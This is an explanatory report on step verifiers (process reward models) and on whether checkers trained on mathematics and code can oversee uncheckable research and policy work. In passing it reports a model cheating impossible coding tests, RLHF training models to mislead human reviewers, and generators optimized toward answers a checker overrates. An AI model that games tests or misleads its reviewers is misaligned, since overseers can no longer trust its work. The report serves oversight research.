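# Verifiers trained on checkable answers as overseers of uncheckable work

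## Step verifiers and the problem of supervising work that people cannot check

A step verifier, also called a process reward model (PRM), is a language model that reads a piece of reasoning and scores each step for correctness. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many attempted solutions, or to train the model that writes them. Much of the early work on step verifiers concerned school and competition mathematics, where a model can write a page of algebra with an error in a single line. Step verifiers are one kind of checker, a model that judges other models' work. Checkers matter outside mathematics because AI systems now produce a great deal of work that nobody reads closely, and some that people would misjudge even if they read it.

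### Why human review falls short

Part of the problem is volume. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything experts cannot understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

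People can supervise work that is too long to read if a computer can check it. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and nobody could have read it in a day. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's tools and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. Only a small part needed human judgement, because experts had to make sure that the statement at the top really was the Riemann hypothesis.

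Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The lack of clear criteria is not a problem in itself, because people can reliably recognise a picture of a bus without being able to specify exactly what makes it one. Deciding what an experiment on a small test model implies about a much more capable model is hard to supervise because experts can all go wrong in the same direction. The paper's example of such a shared error is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light.

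AI work may make such errors harder to catch. Developers train models partly on human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which weeds out the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers and compared the verdicts with known correct ones. After the training, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems, while the model got no better at the tasks. The judges had limited time, so the result does not establish what a patient expert would miss, but people who review large volumes of AI output are also short of time.

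### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". An older definition, from 2016, is about how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and the term now covers both problems.

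Most proposals give the human judge help from AI. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides. In critique, a model points out flaws that a person then confirms. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which draws on experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) describes the shared assumption that evaluating work should be easier than producing it, and easier still with an assistant.

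Bowman and colleagues tested a very simple version using sandwiching, an experimental design in which a model knows more about the task than the human participants but less than experts. Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The researchers could calculate those figures only because the questions had known answers.

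Leike also describes a different route, generalization, in which developers train a model on tasks that people can supervise and hope the ability carries over to tasks they cannot. Bowkis and colleagues name the same two routes for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Moving a verifier from mathematics to policy analysis relies on generalization, even though the verifier is then used as an overseer.

Cost pushes developers toward AI checkers even for work that people could judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, proposes handing routine oversight to cheaper AI judges because careful human review of every action would cost too much. It concedes that these judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed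 code changes. The company estimates that such review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and missed the rest. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using debate or similar protocols in production.

### Kinds of verifier

The generator is the model whose work a checker judges. An outcome verifier (outcome reward model, or ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, and developers train it only on whether the final answer was right. Where they have an answer key, a trusted record of right answers, labeling takes almost no human work because a script can compare the last line with the key. However, the script will also pass a solution in which two errors cancel out.

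A step verifier scores each step of a solution separately. For a solution S with steps s₁, …, sₖ, it outputs k numbers between 0 and 1, each an estimate of whether the corresponding step is correct and follows from the ones before it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of step and outcome verifiers. The OpenAI team built one verifier of each type from GPT-4, had a fixed generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, and took the solution that each verifier scored highest. The step verifier's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, while the outcome verifier did only slightly better than picking the most common answer. Because the two verifiers had been trained on different data, the team also trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using the large step verifier in place of human annotators, and step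 labels again gave better results. The team favours the explanation that a label on a whole solution shows that something went wrong but not where, and most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere.

Verifiers also differ in how they produce a score. A discriminative verifier outputs the number directly, while a generative verifier writes out its checking and then gives a verdict. Either design can judge steps or outcomes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, convert the generative verifier's verdict into a score by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", then averaging over ten or sixteen written checks of the same solution. Training a generative verifier still requires labels. Lee and colleagues had another model write the training checks and kept only those whose verdicts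 agreed with labels they already had.

### Where step labels come from

A script can check final answers but not reasoning steps written in ordinary prose. To judge these steps, developers have mostly used human annotators, sampled continuations or a stronger model.

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label solutions step by step. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative one. They saw no worked solution, but they did see the correct final answer, because it sometimes helped them resolve their own misunderstandings. The team also used the answer key to choose which solutions to show annotators, favouring those that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

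Developers can label steps without annotators by sampling continuations. To score the third step of a solution, for example, a developer has a model finish the solution eight times from that step and counts the endings that match the answer key. If six match, the step scores 0.75. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularised the method, and *MM-PRM* (2025) gives the rationale that a step is probably reliable if continuations from it often reach the right answer. But a capable model may correct a mistaken step later in the solution, which inflates that step's score, and a weak model may fail even after a correct one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the resulting labels as noisy and highly sensitive to which model does the sampling.

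The remaining option is to ask a stronger model. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model look for the earliest bad step in solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions from 14 subjects. They gave the larger model the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. In a spot check of 30 questions, they agreed with 83% of its "all correct" verdicts and 70% of its "contains an error" verdicts. When they withheld both the answer and the definitions, agreement with the "all correct" verdicts fell to 7%. That drop is large, but the sample was small, and because they removed the two together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the answer.

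The best source of labels depends on the task. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares verifiers trained on each source. On ProcessBench, which tests how well verifiers locate errors, human labels did best with 264,000 examples, the model judge came second with 860,000, and sampled continuations did worst despite having the largest dataset. But when the verifiers had to pick the best of eight solutions, sampled continuations did best and human labels did worst. A verifier can evidently be good at choosing answers without being good at finding mistakes, and an overseer of research needs to find mistakes.

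A newer method, in *LeanPRM* (2026), uses step labels from Lean to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Outside such formal tools, almost every method of labelling steps needs an answer key. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which looks for a way to do without one, notes that methods for deriving step labels from outcomes still depend on known final answers. Human experts could label steps without a key, but on a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task their labels would have the same flaws as their judgement. So developers can make good step labels in bulk for mathematics but have no comparable supply for the subjects where they most want a checker. This shortage makes it attractive to train a verifier in one subject and use it in another.

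### From step scores to a chosen answer

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to reduce the step scores to one number. Suppose a verifier scores four steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.80. The minimum is 0.30, which rates the solution no higher than its weakest step. The average is 0.74, so the three high scores largely hide the low one. The last score is 0.80, which is a sensible summary only if the verifier's score for the final step reflects everything before it. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which gives about 0.21 here. This method slightly penalizes long solutions.

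With a pass mark of 0.5, this solution would fail under the minimum and the product but pass under the other two methods. The choice of method matters much less over many problems. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and Lee and colleagues also found only marginal differences. But those results come from ranking many attempts at one problem, so they offer little reassurance to someone who has a single argument to accept or reject.

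There are three common ways to settle on an answer once a generator has written several solutions. Majority voting takes the commonest final answer and uses no checker. Weighted majority voting adds up the verifier's scores for the solutions that share an answer, and takes the answer with the largest total. Best-of-N takes the answer of the single highest-scoring solution among N. The three can disagree, as in this invented case with six solutions:

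| Final answer | Scores of the solutions reaching it | Votes | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.60, 0.55 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Majority voting gives 12, weighted voting 15 and best-of-N 18. Best-of-N depends most on the verifier, because one inflated score decides the answer, and a larger N makes such a score more likely. In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, the outcome verifier's accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems fell slightly as the number of samples grew.

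Majority voting is the baseline that any verifier has to beat. Choosing the most common answer from many samples already improves on a single attempt, so comparing a verifier with a single attempt would credit it with gains that came from sampling. Weighted voting can mislead in the same way, because a useless verifier that gave every solution the same score would reproduce the majority vote and still beat a single attempt. On 45 recent AP Calculus questions (an American school examination), Lightman and colleagues got 80.0% from majority voting, 68.9% from the outcome verifier and 86.7% from the step verifier. The step verifier's lead over voting amounts to three questions. Voting needs final answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it cannot be used for work like policy memos.

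### Choosing answers and training generators

In all these procedures the generator does not change, and the checker only chooses among finished answers. A developer can also use the checker's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to produce more of whatever scores well. *Math-Shepherd* did both. Training against its step verifier raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. Using the verifier to choose among the trained model's answers then raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%.

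A verifier's mistakes affect only the choice at hand when it picks among solutions, but they shape what the generator learns to write when its scores serve as the reward. Lightman and colleagues deliberately used their verifier only to pick solutions, not to train the generator, so their 78.2% is not evidence of how well the same verifier would work as a reward.

The plan is to train a verifier on mathematics and code, where developers can confirm mistakes with an answer key, a proof checker or a set of tests. They would then rely on it to judge scientific, policy or safety reasoning, where often nobody can confirm mistakes in time, and perhaps to train the models that produce that reasoning.

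## What makes an answer checkable, and the argument for transferring a checker

An answer is checkable if the people who need it have a trusted procedure for settling whether it is right, and have the resources to finish running it before they must act. Otherwise it is uncheckable, at least for now, though it can still be right or wrong. Leike frames the problem of supervision as a yes-or-no judgement for which the truth is "out there somewhere" but supervisors usually can't see it. One example is whether a person came to harm at some point during an AI agent's long series of actions.

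### Testing the definition on cases

A Lean proof fits the definition best, since people only have to confirm that it proves the theorem they wanted.

Tests check code only on the cases they cover. Suppose a programmer tests a sorting function on three short lists without repeated numbers. A function that drops duplicates will pass, even though it doesn't sort every list correctly. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that checking code by reading it is tedious, while test cases with ample coverage make any proposed solution quick to check. Thin coverage also makes it easier for a model to cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default.

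A multiple-choice bar-exam question has an answer key, so a script can mark a model's choice. But the model can choose correctly after misreading the statute, and the answer key doesn't cover its reasoning. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether an analogy with an earlier case holds, and a court may never rule on it. A verifier's score on these questions therefore measures something narrower than skill at judging legal argument.

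Sometimes a trusted procedure for checking an answer exists but takes too long. Wei's example is a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a general population. A trial would eventually settle the question, but too late for an official who has to issue dietary advice this month. Physicists who believed in the luminiferous aether had to wait even longer. Bowkis and colleagues credit experiments in 1887 and special relativity in 1905 with forcing them to abandon it.

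A check can also be too expensive to use. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, sort subjects by how people verify answers in them. People can compare mathematical answers symbolically, run code, and pass engineering designs to a solver, but someone or something has to judge the meaning of a medical answer. They point out that even in the structured subjects, parsers and solvers can be so fragile and expensive that the work is effectively hard to verify at scale.

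An answer is also harder to check if checking it could cause harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note to colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, discusses such cases. Testing a new drug on patients is informative, but a patient may die if the drug fails. Experiments in a petri dish are safe but less informative. Similarly, developers could learn whether a superintelligent system is misaligned by deploying it, but if it is, deploying it would cause a catastrophe.

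A claim that a system is secure raises a different problem, because a check can refute it but not confirm it. Any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, another of Wei's examples, but nobody can verify in the same way that it has no exploitable flaw.

HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, is a recent case. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, but this established only that the reviewers had not found an attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in 60 hours, working with one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but had left open whether anyone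 could find such a symmetry in HAWK. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on July 29, 2026, a day after Anthropic published its result, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The refutation was easy to verify because the attack runs from start to finish on a computer. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but nobody can run that attack because it requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model found the improvement in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

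Developers training a checker on security work can reward it for reporting a flaw that turns out to be real, but they have no equally trustworthy label for "no flaws here".

### Verifier's law and fuzzy tasks

Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to solve it. Wei loosely calls the relationship proportional, without giving measurements, but is specific about what makes training easier: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank as well as pass or fail. Under those conditions, a model can learn from many attempts, each with an informative score.

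Wei's evidence is that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular. Results on popular benchmarks therefore offer little evidence about tasks that lack the properties.

The law concerns how easily developers can train a model to solve problems, and does not settle whether a model can learn to check them. It still matters to the transfer plan. If it is true, generators will improve fastest where checks already exist, and a learned checker would be valuable for supplying scores elsewhere. However, Wei also expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. If skill at solving problems is largely limited to verifiable tasks, skill at checking them may be too.

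Some of Wei's examples also count against the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Sudoku fits the assumption, because a grid is hard to fill in and trivial to check. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, which suggests that policy memos would also be hard to check.

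Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, as they do about a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them, for example when judging the implications of a research paper. They treat crisp and fuzzy as ends of a spectrum, and their hard-to-supervise tasks are a subset of the fuzzy ones.

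A question can be crisp without being easy to check, and people can sometimes judge fuzzy work well. Whether a diet lengthens lives is a fairly crisp question, but nobody can answer it this month. Writing is fuzzy, yet people judge it well enough to train models on it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) instead sorts tasks by how people evaluate them, into tasks where the aim is to make a number go up, normal science, and conceptual research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating normal science because humanity has a good track record there. The main way to evaluate conceptual research is that "humans think about it", which Carlsmith considers comparatively underpowered.

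Checkability also changes over time. A new tool can make work checkable, as Lean has done for proofs too long for anyone to read. So can preparing an answer key or a good set of tests, which Wei describes as research done in advance. But AI can produce results faster than people can confirm them. Anthropic's cryptography researchers spent the vast majority of their time over several months verifying what Claude had found.

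### Four shifts a checker may face

A checker that works on its training problems may meet new conditions in use. Suppose developers train one on school algebra that a small model has solved. Four things could then change:

| Shift | Example | Can developers still measure accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems | Olympiad problems in place of school algebra | Yes, with a key to the new problems |
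| Stronger generator | The same algebra, solved by a much larger model | Yes, with the same key |
| New subject | Multiple-choice law questions | Yes, for the final answers |
| No answer key | A legal brief on an unsettled point | Only indirectly |

Real uses often combine these. A laboratory that uses its mathematics verifier to check a frontier model's safety research faces all four at once, while an experiment usually isolates one or two. The law exam changes the subject but still has an answer key, so a good result there doesn't show how well the verifier would judge the brief, which has none.

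Harder problems can make a checker less useful even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a checker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator gets 80 of 100 easy problems right, the checker passes 72 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 97% of what it passes is right. If the generator gets only 20 of 100 hard problems right, the checker passes 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so only 69% of what it passes is right. In practice, its error rates would probably rise too, because the checker has more trouble following harder work.

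A stronger generator produces a larger share of right answers, but its remaining mistakes may be subtler or unlike any in the checker's training. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make some errors that do not resemble human ones, and a checker trained on a small model's algebra mistakes could miss them.

### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on a transferred checker needs all of the following:

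1. Training on checkable work produces a checker that is accurate on such work.
2. In that training, the checker learns to find errors in a way that does not depend on the subject.
3. This skill, together with what the model already knows, is enough for judging the target work.
4. The checker stays accurate on harder work, with stronger generators, and when developers optimize generators against its verdicts.
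5. People can establish premises 2 to 4 before they rely on the checker.

Premise 1 has the most direct support, from experiments like the one by Lightman and colleagues. But "accurate" has to mean accurate in the way the target requires, which for research includes finding mistakes as well as picking the best of many solutions.

The second premise requires that training on mathematics teaches a model to catch mistakes that occur in every subject, such as contradicting an earlier step, omitting a case, or assuming the conclusion, and not only mathematical mistakes, such as dividing by an expression that could be zero. Testing this in law, for example, requires comparing the verifier's score with that of the same model without the mathematical training. A good score alone would not be enough, because the underlying language model may have been able to judge legal answers before it was trained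 as a verifier.

Even a checker with a perfectly general skill could fail for lack of knowledge or judgement, which is why premise 3 is separate. For example, a memo might recommend a congestion charge because traffic fell by 12% in another city after it introduced one. A checker might point out that something else could have caused the fall, but it would need facts about that city to assess how likely that is. It would also need judgement that competition mathematics rarely exercises to assess whether the result would carry over to a different city. A checker that flagged every such gap would reject nearly all policy work, since policy conclusions almost never follow with certainty from the evidence.

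Premise 4 covers changes that happen after the checker has passed its tests. Optimization is the hardest of these to handle, because it steers generators toward answers the checker scores too highly. Choosing the best of many samples by the checker's score does this to some degree, and training a generator on those scores does it much more strongly.

The first four premises could be true and the fifth false. The checker would then be reliable, but nobody would have good grounds for relying on it. Uncheckable work by definition lacks the answer key normally used to measure a checker's error rate, so support for premise 5 has to come from indirect tests or from a theory of how models generalize.

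Less ambitious uses of the checker don't need the full argument. If people still read every memo and use the checker only to decide which to read first, a missed error does little harm. The full argument matters when the checker's approval replaces a human reading, or when its scores are used to train the next generator.

### Who holds versions of the argument

Few people have defended all five premises together, but several developers and researchers hold something close to parts of them.

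Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, proposed using scalable oversight wherever it works and generalization wherever it doesn't, for example on tasks where evaluating work is no easier than producing it. In one version, people label answers with AI assistance, and developers use the labels to train their strongest model as a reward model, then use its scores to train AI agents. This relies on something like premises 3 and 4, although the labels come from human judgement rather than a mathematics answer key. Leike disliked the "leap of faith on generalization" needed to apply the method to tasks that nobody can evaluate, and acknowledged that the team had not yet studied how such a reward model holds up under optimization. It would be safer to use the reward model as a second opinion on a system that developers had trained by other means.

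Just over two years later, Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic about alignment in general. But *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though the team's research on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning. If that is right, those tasks are poor stand-ins for research judgement, where reasoning presumably does help, and the disappointing results are weak evidence against premise 3. Leike is optimistic partly because researchers can work around this problem by making progress measurable in many areas of alignment and having models replicate the most interesting findings many times.

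Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects broader training to produce the transfer. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compares reinforcement learning with early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of text, much of it fan fiction as he recalls, and generalized much less well than GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. When Patel suggested that the emphasis on verification showed a lack of faith in generalization, Amodei replied, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He still had a small doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR, or writing a novel.

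Amodei was talking about models that do the work, so the remarks support premises 2 and 3 only if checking generalizes in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues also dispute the inference. They concede that models write well, but argue that training on human feedback or on AI critiques of similar tasks explains this better than transfer from verifiable work does, because people can judge writing reliably. Human feedback is unreliable on hard-to-supervise tasks, so their explanation gives no reason to expect the same success there.

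Others expect training to transfer, but to help less than training on the target task itself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with Amodei but adds that models tend to do less well outside the tasks they trained on. It also points out that more work is verifiable than one might think, because many larger tasks have verifiable components. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, has guessed how much less the training would help when the tasks are closely related. For example, a model learning to compare the clarity of two proofs might need 3 to 10 times as many training samples if it trained on olympiad problems instead of on such comparisons. Writing a policy memo is much less similar to solving olympiad problems than comparing proofs is.

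The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has put a version of the plan into practice. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot's model Kimi K2 acts as its own critic on tasks without verifiable rewards, comparing pairs of its answers against written rubrics. Kimi's announcement of the model gives a research report as a typical example of such a task. Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of preference data rather than on mathematics. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with the model's attempts at tasks that do have verifiable rewards. Moonshot calls this "transfer learning" and writes that it grounds the critic's more subjective judgements in verifiable data.

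This comes very close to premises 2 and 3. It also depends on premise 4, because the generator is trained on the critic's preferences. The engineers credit their framework with improvements in areas from creative writing to complex reasoning. But the framework also includes the preference data and the rubrics, so those gains do not isolate the effect of what the critic learned from verifiable tasks.

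The engineers also acknowledge that the critic may favour answers that sound confident even where the question is ambiguous, which matters for research and policy work. Their rubrics penalize hedges such as "this may not be accurate" and reward a single decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation. Updating the critic on mathematics problems would not obviously correct this, since those problems usually have a single decisive answer.

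## How verifiers trained on mathematics, code and logic perform in other subjects

Several research groups have run cleaner tests of premise 2 than Kimi K2 provides. They take a verifier trained only on mathematics, code or formal logic, give it work from another subject that still has an answer key, and measure whether its scores are useful there.

### Mathematics verifiers on college exam questions

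Zeng and colleagues covered the widest range of subjects. They took up to 150 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, and had a small general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 16 solutions to each question. A verifier scored every step, and each solution's score was its lowest step score. They then chose an answer by majority vote, weighting each solution by its score, and compared the results with those of an unweighted majority vote.

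The table below shows the baseline accuracy and the gain over it, in percentage points, for three verifiers. The first two are mathematics verifiers trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM started from a model specialized in mathematics, and LlamaPRM800K started from a general one. The third, VersaPRM, is LlamaPRM800K trained further on the team's model-labelled solutions from all 14 subjects.

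| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
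| All except mathematics | 56.61 | +0.71 | +1.10 | +3.68 |

There were 145 law questions, so Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gain in law amounts to half a question. Its gain in mathematics amounts to about seven. (In their abstract, Zeng and colleagues credit this verifier with a gain of 1.3 points in law. Their full results give 0.35 for it and 1.31 for Math-Shepherd, so the abstract's figure probably belongs to Math-Shepherd.)

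VersaPRM's results show that there was room for improvement in law and philosophy. The 16 solutions often included a right answer that the vote had missed, and a verifier with suitable training could find it.

Weighted voting is also a lenient test, because it can still do about as well as majority voting when the verifier has no useful knowledge of law. Best-of-N is stricter because it chooses an answer by the verifier's scores alone. When Zeng and colleagues used best-of-N, VersaPRM still beat majority voting outside mathematics, but the publicly available mathematics verifiers did not, even in the group that contains physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science.

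An earlier paper, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), isolated the effect of step labels by comparing step and outcome verifiers trained on mathematics, code and conversation. The step verifiers learned from step labels on mathematics and final labels on everything else, while the outcome verifiers had only final labels. When each verifier picked the best of 64 solutions, step labels consistently helped on mathematics. Results were mixed on graduate-level science questions and programming problems. With 9 billion parameters, the step verifier did better than the outcome verifier of the same size on programming but worse on science, and with 32 billion the pattern was reversed.

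If learning to check steps in mathematics had taught verifiers to check steps in general, the advantage should have appeared in both subjects. Hou and colleagues used only outcome verifiers when they later trained generators, and they advise developers to produce step labels for every task the developers care about.

### From mathematics to code

Mathematics verifiers have transferred best to programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two step-level verifiers from the same 72-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and one on code, and had each pick the best of eight programs. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, majority voting solved 15.6% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The code verifier raised this to 18.7% and the mathematics verifier to 22.6%. On MBPP+, a set of simpler Python problems,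 the code verifier scored 78.6%, the mathematics verifier 77.3% and majority voting 73.7%.

The team tried three generators on four benchmarks. The mathematics verifier beat voting in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It beat the code verifier in eight, tied in two and lost in two, both times on MBPP+. But its average lead over voting shrank as the generators improved, from about 4.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter generator to 2.4 with a 32-billion-parameter one and 1.1 with QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length. (For QwQ, the verifiers chose among only four programs, which also leaves less to gain.)

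These are the most encouraging results for premise 2, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the code verifier may have been a weak comparison. Language models wrote all of its labels, and the team kept only those on which several models agreed about where the error was. The mathematics labels drew on PRM800K's human annotations and Math-Shepherd's sampled continuations. Second, voting works poorly for programs, because two correct programs can look very different. With the smallest generator, voting improved on a single attempt by only 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench.

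Third, Chen and colleagues did not test the 72-billion-parameter model as a judge before its training in mathematics. A model of that size can probably tell a good short program from a bad one without that training. The experiment therefore shows that a mathematics verifier is useful for choosing programs, but not that training in mathematics taught it to judge them.

### Verifiers trained on formal logic and proofs

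*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares trained verifiers with an untrained model. Its method, FoVer, trains verifiers on formal logic and formal proofs, where software can label every step without human annotators.

For logic, the labels come from Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Suppose a problem gives three facts: A → B ("if A, then B"), B → C, and A. A model sets out to prove C in two steps:

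1. From A → B and A, it concludes B.
2. From B and A → B, it concludes C.

To check a step, Z3 looks for a case in which the cited facts are true and the conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1, because B must be true if A and A → B are true, so the step is correct. It finds one for step 2, because both cited facts can be true when B is true and C is false, so the step is wrong. C does follow from the original facts, but only through B → C, which step 2 did not use.

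For proofs, the team restated school-level word problems as theorems and used Isabelle, a proof checker. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so to label every step, the team checked one step at a time and marked the others "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a step without proof.

The two sources together gave 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on these steps, then had each verifier pick the best of seven solutions to problems in ordinary language. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers on tasks unlike those in training:

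| Task | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (does one sentence follow from another?) | 69.2 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| ANLI (a harder test of the same skill) | 26.4 | 30.0 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| Working out when someone was free | 90.4 | 97.2 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.0 | 96.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Sorting words | 41.6 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
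| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

The largest gain is on HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly infers one sentence from another because they share words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". Llama's gains on HANS and the three puzzle tasks are statistically significant, but none of Qwen's changes are. The team used at most 250 questions from each large dataset, so Llama's fall on MMLU-Pro is about five questions and Qwen's rise is about six. Neither change is good evidence that formal training helps or harms judgement of college subjects.

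Some of the gains may also disappear with better models. FoVer training raised Llama's average score on five benchmarks from 75.3 to 80.8, but it raised the average of Qwen 3 4B, a newer and stronger model, only from 86.5 to 87.2.

### How the baseline changes the result

One of the verifiers that Kamoi and colleagues tested for comparison was trained on PRM800K's human labels. It scored 62.0 on the non-mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a significant improvement of four points over untrained Qwen. It appears to be the same verifier that gained only 0.71 points outside mathematics in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

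The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Zeng and colleagues compared the verifier with majority voting, while Kamoi and colleagues compared it with an untrained model that did the same job. Suppose that majority voting gets 60% of questions right, an untrained verifier's choices get 50% and a trained verifier's choices get 56%. Training has improved the verifier, but a developer would still get more correct answers by counting votes. Conversely, a verifier can beat voting with skills that it had before it was trained as a verifier.

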